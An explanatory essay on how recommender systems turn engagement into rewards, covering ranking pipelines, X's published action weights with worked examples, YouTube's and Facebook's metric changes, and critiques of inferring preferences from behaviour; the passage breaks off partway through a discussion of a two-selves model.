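# Engagement Metrics as Rewards in Recommender Systems and What They Assume about Users and Interfaces

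## How a recommender turns behaviour into a reward

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each person. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, and the product suggestions on Amazon. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that this matters for news because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Amazon ran the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted recommenders in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

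Most recommender systems order items by how likely a person is to interact with them. Recorded interactions, such as clicks, replies, minutes watched and return visits the next day, are usually called engagement. A recommender's reward is the number engineers build it to maximize, and on commercial platforms they compute it mainly from engagement. Engagement then serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody measures, such as whether the person was glad of what they saw. How good a proxy it is depends on assumptions made at several points between a user's tap and the launch of a new model.

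### One request through a feed

When someone opens an app, or scrolls past the last loaded post, the app requests more items. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the pipeline that follows, which is much the same on all the large platforms. Moderation filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remainder, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so plausible ones, using a fast method because a thorough one would take too long. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order so that one author or one story does not fill the screen. This last step often serves engagement too, because a monotonous feed may hold attention in the short term but weaken a person's use of the platform later (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *Recommender Systems 101*, 2025). A single browsing session contains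 many requests, and each one runs the whole pipeline again (*DEGR*, a 2026 paper on re-ranking).

LinkedIn's feed shows the ranking step in detail. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, present the model that now orders most of the feed on a network of 1.2 billion members. It typically scores 512 candidate posts per request, within a few hundred milliseconds. Its main input is a history of up to 1,000 posts that the member saw, each paired with what the member did about it. From this history, and from facts such as a post's popularity, the model estimates a probability for each action that interests LinkedIn: that the member will like the post, comment on it, share it, or stay on it beyond a set time. (Dwell time, the time an item stays open or on screen, usually passes for a sign of interest.)

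A formula then turns the probabilities into one number. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each w is a weight. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by its weight and adds the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it ranks higher even though the member is much less likely to react to it. Better prediction would not change this result. Engineers train the prediction models only for accuracy, and whoever sets the weights decides how much each action is worth. The code X has published for its For You feed ranks posts by the same kind of weighted combination. Platforms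 also add terms that do not predict engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news, and Thorburn and colleagues conclude that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

LinkedIn applies further business rules, shows the posts and logs what the member does. Each post shown can become a training example, labelled with the actions that followed or with their absence. Because posts without a click are so common, LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of them for training. It updates its ranking models on the new data every day, and the loop repeats. Members can react only to the slate, the set of items on display, so the system cannot learn from reactions to posts it never showed.

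Some newer systems replace several stages of the pipeline with one model that generates the whole slate, but the objective has changed less than the architecture. *TGR* (2026), which describes such a design, gives watch time, time in the app, completion and satisfaction as examples of what the slate should maximise.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an opinion that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company logs as evidence of preference without the person offering it as an opinion, such as finishing a video, buying a book or pausing over a photograph. Likes fall somewhere between the two. Thorburn and colleagues class them as explicit, but people also like posts to greet a friend, and the weighted score includes a like as one more predicted action.

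In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe how behaviour logs differ from ratings. They were building a television recommender and had viewing logs but no ratings. Behaviour logs contain no clear dislikes, since a person who skipped a show may have hated it, never heard of it or been out that evening. They are also noisy, because a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may be asleep in front of the set. A large number in a log indicates confidence that a person likes something more than it indicates how strongly they like it, since someone may watch their favourite film once and a pleasant series every week.

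Their model starts with r, the amount of a show a person watched, where 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means two complete viewings. It sets a preference p to 1 if r is above zero and to 0 otherwise. It also gives each p a confidence c = 1 + 40r, where 40 is a constant that worked well in their tests. Watching 70% of a show yields a preference of 1 with confidence 29, two full viewings yield a preference of 1 with confidence 81, and a show never watched yields a preference of 0 with confidence 1. The model then learns a list of numbers for each person and each show so that multiplying the two lists together gives a result close to p, weighting each squared error by c. This handles the ambiguity of not watching well, but watching can never count against a show. A viewer who watched 70% of a show and resented it is recorded as liking it, with confidence 29.

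Companies had started with ratings. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million of them and offered a million dollars for the most accurate recommendation algorithm. YouTube also had a five-star scale, but it carried little information because the overwhelming majority of videos had the top rating. YouTube reported this in a September 2009 blog post, *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, and asked whether a thumbs up or down would work better. It soon replaced the stars with thumbs in a redesign, as eWeek's *YouTube Simplifies UI* reported. But Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, trained their model mainly on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example, because YouTube had orders of magnitude more viewing history than explicit feedback. The gap mattered most for obscure videos, which hardly anyone rates.

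A shortage of ratings explains less of Netflix's turn to behavioural signals. Variety reported in March 2017 that the company had at one point held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated over 50 titles. The company was responding to a mismatch between ratings and viewing. Members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, then a vice president of product, concluded that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important." He was probably right about predicting what people will play next, but that doesn't establish that viewing is also the better guide to what people want. Assuming that it is means relying on revealed preference, a preference inferred from what someone chose or did.

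Netflix still asked members for ratings, but replaced stars with thumbs. In its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix explained that many members had mistaken the stars for a public review score like those on shopping sites. In tests, thumbs brought in 200% more ratings. Part of the earlier trouble with explicit feedback therefore came from how Netflix asked for it, though thumbs no longer distinguished films that members found tolerable from films they loved.

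### Two senses of reward

Engineers use the word "reward" in a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, it is the weighted score above, or any similar number that a system sorts by. A ranker that sorts this way handles each request separately. It puts the items with the best predicted immediate reaction first, and ignores how today's slate will affect tomorrow's visit unless someone has added a prediction for that.

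The strict sense comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act over a series of steps. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, set out how recommendation fits the scheme. The state is the person's history so far, the action is to recommend an item, and the reward R is a number computed from the person's feedback. The program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the discounted sum of rewards to come:

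G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reaction counts, and near 1 later reactions count almost as much. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per click, a video that gets a click and ends the visit has a value of 1. A video that gets no click but leads to clicks on the next two items has a value of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the program recommends it over the first, while a ranker that scored only the next click would not.

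The formula doesn't specify what R counts or how far ahead the sum runs, so a recommender that uses it can still be short-sighted. YouTube has used a recommender of this type. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its main metric was watch time and its reward horizon was only 4 to 10 hours. The reported gains in live tests were fractions of a percent.

The program also cannot experiment freely on people. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learns only from sessions recorded under an earlier policy. Its engineers correct for this by weighting each logged step by the new policy's probability of choosing that item, divided by the old policy's probability. The correction cannot account for items that the old policy never showed.

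Pinterest, where people collect images called pins, has tried to reward longer-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal reward of 1 if a user returns within a given time and 0 if not. The team judged this retention reward too sparse and delayed to optimise directly, and hard to credit to any one recommendation, so they looked for behaviour within a session that precedes retention. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they compared the roughly 4% who went on to be active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Saving pins and moving deeply from one pin to related ones predicted this increase in activity. Clicks were a positive sign under one way of normalising the data, but a negative one when measured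 per pin shown and compared with the user's own recent habits.

Pinterest now rewards a recommendation with a discounted sum of the user's later actions in the session, such as saves and downloads, and penalises it if the user opens it and quickly leaves. Engagement and retention both rose in Pinterest's live experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis behind this choice of reward was observational. Its model also had modest predictive power (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). The reward uses saves as a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for long-term value to the user.

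### A/B tests and launch metrics

Before releasing a model with a higher reward to the public, companies run an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their metrics. LinkedIn's key metrics for the feed are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. Its new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and the volume of those interactions by 3.52% compared with the previous ranker, with no significant change for new members. LinkedIn chose this design over an earlier candidate built on a large language model, which had looked promising on recorded data but never did better than the existing ranker with live users.

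A recommender can improve on its internal reward without improving the engagement metrics measured at launch. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one version of a recommender improved on some offline reward measures but produced no significant change in the main engagement metrics when it went live. A modified version, tested in a different period, raised dwell time by 0.23%.

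Launch decisions thus reward engagement a second time, and they affect button sizes, page layouts and notification schedules as well as ranking. If a team tests twenty changes and keeps those that raise time spent, it will optimise its product for time spent even if the ranking formula has no term for it. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, connect the two levels directly by using an algorithm to choose the weights that maximise an overriding metric such as retention. Random assignment lets a company separate the effect of a change from the habits of the people who receive it, but the comparison covers only the outcomes that the company records during the test.

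### The practical case for engagement

A company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic benefit, but these goals don't help it choose between two posts for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace such a small decision to its long-term effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives this as the central reason for using engagement, which provides feedback on every post in the feed. By its estimate, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos, more than anyone could be asked about in a survey.

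Behavioural data is easy to collect because people produce it by using the product, and it arrives fast enough for LinkedIn to retrain every day. Frequency also matters when choosing among behavioural signals. On the live-streaming service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) used clicks as the reward because they were more frequent and more stable than follows or gifts. In a two-week test, the click rate rose by 0.392% and watch time, which was not the target, rose by 0.689%.

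Behaviour is also personal and often informative. When LinkedIn gave its new model each member's raw history, it could drop about 80% of the old ranker's input features. Predictions for individuals remain weak, since people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, but the same methods are good at finding what will appeal to large audiences or to small ones with particular tastes. Anyone who would discard engagement also has to answer Stray and colleagues' question of what the system should optimise for instead.

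Most of this evidence concerns how well behaviour predicts further behaviour. A company that treats a rise in engagement as a benefit to people must also assume that the events in the log express the preferences of the account's owner, and that people who click and reply often can represent those who seldom do. It must assume that an action means the same thing on any screen, layout or device, although a larger like button attracts more likes for the same post. Finally, it must assume that more clicking, watching and returning is good for the person who does it and for anyone else the result affects.

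## Which actions count and how much each is worth

X, formerly Twitter, orders its For You feed with a plain weighted sum. Elon Musk's AI company xAI publishes the code, and the accompanying documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), gives the formula as:

Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The symbol Σ means "add up over every action on the list". For each candidate post, a model called Phoenix uses what the viewer liked, replied to and shared in the past to estimate the probability that the viewer will take each action.

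The documentation lists fifteen predicted actions. Eleven raise a post's score: liking it, replying to it, reposting it, quoting it with a comment, clicking on it, opening the author's profile, watching the video, enlarging the photo, sharing the post, dwelling on it and following the author. Four lower the score: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Newer code divides sharing into copying a post's link, sending the post in a direct message and sharing it by other means, each with its own weight.

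Drawing up this list involves judgments about what matters. It includes only actions the app can record when they happen, so it misses, for example, a viewer's regret the next morning over an argument. The list also fixes in advance whether an action counts for or against a post. A reply counts in a post's favour whether the viewer is congratulating the author or insulting them, because Phoenix predicts only whether the viewer will reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code that Twitter released in 2023, found that the older ranker also treated angry and friendly replies alike.

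xAI writes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system, leaving Phoenix to learn relevance from behaviour. That is a claim about the predictions. The weights are still constants in a configuration file, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August 2026 code, points out.

### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its weights in the spring of 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called this the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula, though Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* judged the release as a whole incomplete and highly redacted. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers soon replaced some of the weights,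 which they said were left over from the era of Jack Dorsey, the company's co-founder and former chief executive.

In Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Partridge (2026) notes in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* that this is 150 times the weight of a like.

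On 13 August 2026, X released more of its code, including the weights then in use. According to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, the new codebase was roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. The table compares the 2023 and 2026 weights. A dash means the 2023 formula or the 2026 list has no matching term.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
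| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Share by other means | – | 2 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Click on the post | – | 0.4 |
| Open an external link | – | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | – | 0.05 |
| Each second of dwell time | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
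| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The −74 appears three times because in 2023 a single prediction covered "not interested", mutes and blocks. The older formula also gave weights of 10 to 12 to opening a conversation or profile and then doing something there, such as liking a post or staying for two minutes. Opening a profile now has a weight of zero.

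Several people read the August file and reported the same values, including Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, for the Russian site SecurityLab; the agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*; and a Business Insider reporter whose figures Social Media Today relayed. X has since changed some of the weights. Mick, who goes through each release with Claude's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of a click had fallen to 0.274. The weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, while reports and copied links kept their August weights.

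Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. Whether the new figure for "not interested" is a tougher penalty, as Mick presents it, therefore depends on which action it is compared with. The penalty fell from 86.4 times the weight of a like in August to 78.7 times in December, but it grew by 29% relative to the weight of a copied link.

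### Why the weights multiply probabilities

The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like the post and the probability that the same viewer will report it, not counts of likes or reports. Soon after the August release, people were saying that one report cancels out 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. Antipov reports that X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this claim. A post with a million likes gets no direct credit for them in this sum if Phoenix predicts that the current viewer will scroll past.

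Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. According to X's comment, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. For example, if the probability of a like were 5% and the probability of a report were exactly a thousandth of that, 0.005%, the like term would add 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the report term would subtract 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117. So at average rates, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

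A weight determines how much a change in an action's probability changes the score. Under the August weights, raising the probability that the viewer will copy the link by one percentage point adds 0.2 to the score, as much as raising the probability of a like by 40 percentage points. But X may not consider a copied link 40 times as valuable as a like. Foreground Digital reports that, according to a comment above the weights, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often people do it. Copying a link may have a weight of 20 because X values it highly or because people rarely do it. Outsiders can't separate these effects without knowing how often people take each action.

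The penalties are hard to interpret. Blocking an author is more drastic than muting one, but it has only about half the weight. X may consider blocks less serious than mutes, or its users may block more often than they mute.

Predicting reactions for each viewer also limits how much a hostile group can lower a post's ranking by reporting it. Antipov writes that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that X counts it for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. Reports from people who reached the post through a shared link should therefore not have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation, model training or other systems outside the formula.

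For dwell time, Phoenix predicts a number of seconds rather than a probability, and each second has a weight of 0.004. The separate yes-or-no prediction that the viewer will dwell at all has a weight of zero. It takes 125 predicted seconds to match a like predicted with certainty, but the seconds add up because people spend at least a moment on almost every post they see and like very few of them.

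### Two posts compared

The weights below are from August 2026, and the other figures are invented. Post A might be an acquaintance's holiday photo, and post B a provocative remark about politics.

| Action | Weight | Prediction for A | Adds to A | Prediction for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
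| Dwell time | 0.004 | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 30 seconds | 0.120 |
| **Score** | | | **0.157** | | **0.263** |

B ranks first because of replies, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like A and five times as likely to report B. Dwell time contributes the most to A's score, although it has the smallest weight in the table.

The ranking is sensitive to predictions about very rare events. If the predicted chance of a report on B were one in 1,000 instead of one in 2,000, B would score 0.146 and A would come first. Phoenix has very few reports from which to learn that difference.

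The order changes if the viewer and A's author follow each other. Since July 2026 X has given replies extra weight in this case, and the August code sets that weight at 20 instead of 5. The reply term for A rises from 0.05 to 0.20, which brings its score to 0.307 and puts it ahead of B. Phoenix's predictions for the two posts are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the weight X gives a reply.

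X also adjusts the sum before ranking the posts. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. If B came from an account the viewer doesn't follow, its score would drop to 0.197, still above A's original 0.157. When several posts by one author are being ranked, the first keeps its full score, the next 62.5% and the one after that 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. X can also lift a post that few people have seen to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. With these rules, X makes judgments about variety and newcomers that aren't part of the engagement weights.

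### The reply change and ragebait

Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced the change for mutual follows on 13 July 2026. He called it a small tweak to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). He said the ranker had lacked information about mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in the replies and the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of strangers (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

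The change is narrower than a general preference for friends, because the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 only for original posts by a mutual. A friend's reposts and replies get nothing extra. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls the change "a bet on conversation", which fits because the bonus multiplies the predicted probability of a reply. A friend's post that the viewer has a 5% chance of answering gains 0.75, while one with a 0.1% chance gains 0.015, so friends whose posts don't invite replies benefit little.

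In August Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), an article about a study of values in X's feed that used data from 2024. He wrote that the finding was no longer true. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke angry responses), and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. But he said that X had since given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

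In the August code, the reply weight for mutuals is 20, which is four times the ordinary weight of 5, not fifteen times. Bier most likely described an addition of 15 as a multiplication by 15. X could have used a different setting in July, before it published any 2026 weights, but the code it released five days before his post already added 15.

Bier's claim about the effect is harder to assess because he didn't say how X had defined ragebait, whose feeds it had measured or whether it had run an A/B test. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reported the claim but added that the reporter's own feed suggested otherwise. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a LessWrong forum post, compared one user's feed before and after the change and found that the share of the first 300 items from accounts the user followed had risen from 27%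 to 37%. That is consistent with a feed showing more friends, but the comparison covers only one account and doesn't measure ragebait.

Outsiders also cannot calculate the effect of a weight from its value. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this point in 2023 about Twitter's ranking boost for paying subscribers. Their gain in reach might have been smaller or larger than the multipliers in the code, because ranking changes what people see and how they react, and those reactions feed back into the ranking. Only Twitter could know the size of the gain, and only if it had tested the boost.

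The mechanism is plausible but limited. The boost lifts friends' posts above a stranger's provocation without changing the provocation's own score (in the worked example, B scores 0.263 before and after). It can therefore do little for someone who has few mutual follows or whose friends seldom post. It would also promote a friend's post that was likely to start a quarrel.

In November, X tried to deal with some provocations directly by adding labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its description of the reply label, predicted replies will not count towards such a post's ranking. By December the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates in each feed. Mick thinks the rule is probably in force but could not confirm it, because the final switch is missing from the public code. If the rule is in force, X has begun to judge why people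 reply as well as whether they will, although a sincere post that makes people furious would still get the full reply weight.

### YouTube's change to watch time

YouTube had faced the same choices years earlier. Until 2012 its recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted in full even if the viewer left after five seconds. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching, and that August it explained the change to video makers in a post on its blog, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views fell by 20% at once. YouTube kept the change because it regarded time watched as better evidence of value to the viewer.

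*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube's ranker later put this into practice. The model learns from past impressions, or times the site showed someone a video. In training, each impression that led to a view is weighted by the seconds watched, and each ignored impression has a weight of one. The odds the model learns are then roughly the total seconds watched divided by the number of ignored impressions. To use invented figures, if YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people watch it for an average of 300 seconds, the odds are 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1, close to the true average of 6 seconds per impression. If another video, also shown 1,000 times, has a more tempting thumbnail and draws 60 people for 20 seconds each, its odds are 1,200 / 940, or about 1.3. The more tempting video would rank first by clicks but ranks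 second by expected watch time.

Weighting each click by the number of seconds watched removes the need for an arbitrary fixed weight, but it assumes that the tenth minute is worth as much as the first. It also makes the score depend on the length of the video, just as the dwell time of a post depends on its format.

X may be moving in the same direction. In October 2026, Musk described new models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X had not explained when it would introduce the models or how much weight it would give their predictions relative to existing signals.

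### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook shifted its emphasis from time spent towards conversation. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced in a public post that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook then had to decide which interactions were meaningful. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. These points were multiplied by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, so Facebook gave extra weight to interaction between friends eight years before X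 did. Unlike the weights on X, the points applied to interactions that had taken place, because Facebook used them to measure whether the change was succeeding. Its ranking system then favoured posts that were predicted to produce such interactions.

A long comment can indicate closeness between friends or a fight between strangers, and Facebook's scale gave both a high value. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

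The Washington Post reported in October 2021, based on internal documents, that Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their overall activity on Facebook did not fall.

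### Who sets the numbers

Zuckerberg set Facebook's goal openly, and staff turned it into points. The public learned about the points more than three years later, from leaked documents. At X, Bier announced a change in general terms, and its size became visible a month later. At both companies, the people who set the weights decided how much a reply should count, whose replies should count for more, and how many likes should outweigh the risk of a report.

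Some weights come from a mechanical procedure rather than a judgment of what each action is worth. Twitter's notes on its 2023 ranker describe one such procedure. Engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute a nearly equal amount to the score on average, which meant giving rare actions large weights. This treated all the listed actions as equally important, for lack of a reason to do otherwise. The engineers then adjusted the weights periodically to improve the platform's chosen metrics.

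The recent changes to the weight of "not interested" look like the same kind of adjustment. According to Mick, it went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each step increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which suggests that someone is raising it gradually and watching the results, though the published code doesn't show which results.

Viewers can't change these weights, and the published base weights are the same for everyone. They can change what X predicts they will do by behaving differently, for instance by replying less to posts that annoy them, but they can't tell X that their replies usually mean irritation or that they would rather their replies didn't count.

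## The step from what people do to what they want

X ranks a post higher when it predicts that the viewer will reply. As a business decision, this needs only the assumption that replies keep people using X. The claim that the ranking also serves the viewer needs a longer argument, which companies rarely spell out. One version has four premises:

1. The person chose the item, knowing what else was available and free to do otherwise.
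2. People choose what they prefer.
3. The more a person engages with an item, the more strongly they prefer it.
4. People are better off when they get what they prefer.

If all four premises hold, a recommender that raises engagement makes people better off. Much of the field works as if they do. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that researchers mostly evaluate recommenders with measures such as click-through rate, which use behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. The premises are true often enough to make the argument plausible, but click logs look much the same when they fail.

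### What revealed preference requires

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study consumers without guessing at their feelings. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, the economist infers that she prefers apples. If she buys pears the next day at the same prices, either her preference has changed or her purchases don't reveal a single ranking. Even when the inference holds, it shows only that she ranks apples above pears, not how much she prefers them or what she would have done if the shop had stocked plums.

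Inferring what people want from what they choose requires that they know their options and have preferences among them. These conditions roughly hold in a supermarket but often fail in a feed. A feed shows users only a few of the available items, so someone who watches the best of ten videos might have preferred thousands of others. People may not even have a preference to reveal. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that users often know too little about a catalogue to have fully formed preferences over it, and that using the recommender helps shape those preferences.

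Inferring preferences from behavior also assumes that they don't change while the system learns them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. If someone with no interest in chess sees forty chess clips and starts to enjoy them, the log doesn't show whether the recommender found a taste or created one. The person may welcome the change, and the paper proposes judging it by their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to like chess but not celebrity gossip.

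A choice shows what a person wants only if it is free of compulsion and the person understands it. Stray and colleagues' list of things that make choices misleading includes coercion, addiction, lowered expectations, and the lack of the option a person really wants. Someone who has given up on finding good local news may click on the least bad story every morning, and the system will treat her clicks as a sign that she likes such stories. A person who taps a thumbnail is responding to the thumbnail and may have no idea what the video is like. YouTube partly addressed this problem by moving from clicks to watch time.

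More data does not necessarily correct these errors. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore favour them, and may do so more as it becomes more accurate.

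What people do can be good evidence of what they want, as when someone looks up how to mend a puncture, watches the video to the end and saves it. The claim that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them is therefore too strong if taken literally. A summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), attributes that claim to a 2022 article by Stray, Thorburn and Bengani.

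### When words and actions disagree

A stated preference is what a person reports wanting when asked. A considered preference is what the person would choose with adequate information, options and self-control. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so both behaviour and answers to questions serve as evidence for it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, criticise the field for relying on behaviour alone. By behaviourism they mean favouring implicit feedback over ratings, judging systems by A/B tests of activity instead of by users' accounts of their experience, and ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do. They suggest that such a conflict may arise because people don't understand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide. The other possibility they see is that people are unhappy with their behaviour and want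 to change it, and recommendations based on that behaviour will then entrench it.

Either explanation fits the Netflix members who gave documentaries five stars and then watched silly films. Todd Yellin's conclusion that behaviour was the more important signal assumes the first. The ratings and the viewing may also not have conflicted, if members used the stars to rate a film's quality rather than how much they wanted to see it that evening. Ekstrand and Willemsen report that another Netflix executive, Neil Hunt, said in a 2014 conference talk that the company's key metric, whether people watched films, could not distinguish members who got value from the service from members who were addicted to it.

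The two researchers concede that implicit signals work better in many current applications, and that people may not know what they want until someone shows them some ideas. They also welcome A/B tests. Their case is strongest where people are trying to move away from their past behaviour, for instance by eating better or by clearing their feeds of "hate-reads".

Stated preferences have their own errors. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) states that a rating depends on the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the available reference points and the time since the experience, and advises against treating it as a measurement of one true degree of preference. Stray and colleagues note that people can also misreport on purpose to get better recommendations.

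A recommender can influence the answers people give. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated songs after seeing a system's prediction that they would like or dislike each one. When the system predicted dislike, people rated the same songs about a quarter of a point lower, on normalised scores, if the system was usually right (80% accurate) than if it was usually wrong (20% accurate). Predictions of liking had no such effect. The influence was small, but a company that checks its recommendations by asking for ratings is using evidence that the recommendations have already influenced.

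Considered preference avoids these errors by definition, but it is hypothetical. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) quotes one attempt to make it usable, which counts an outcome as good if the chooser is satisfied with it in retrospect, or would be after acquiring the most relevant knowledge and experience. Researchers can use a survey to find out whether people are satisfied, but they have to judge whether people would be satisfied if they knew more.

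### The two-selves model

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse the case where premise 2 fails and people do not choose what they prefer. They imagine a company that cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only how long they stay. The company is like a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest who emptied it wishes the bowl were somewhere else.

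In the model, each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's actual preferences. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still has an interest in more.
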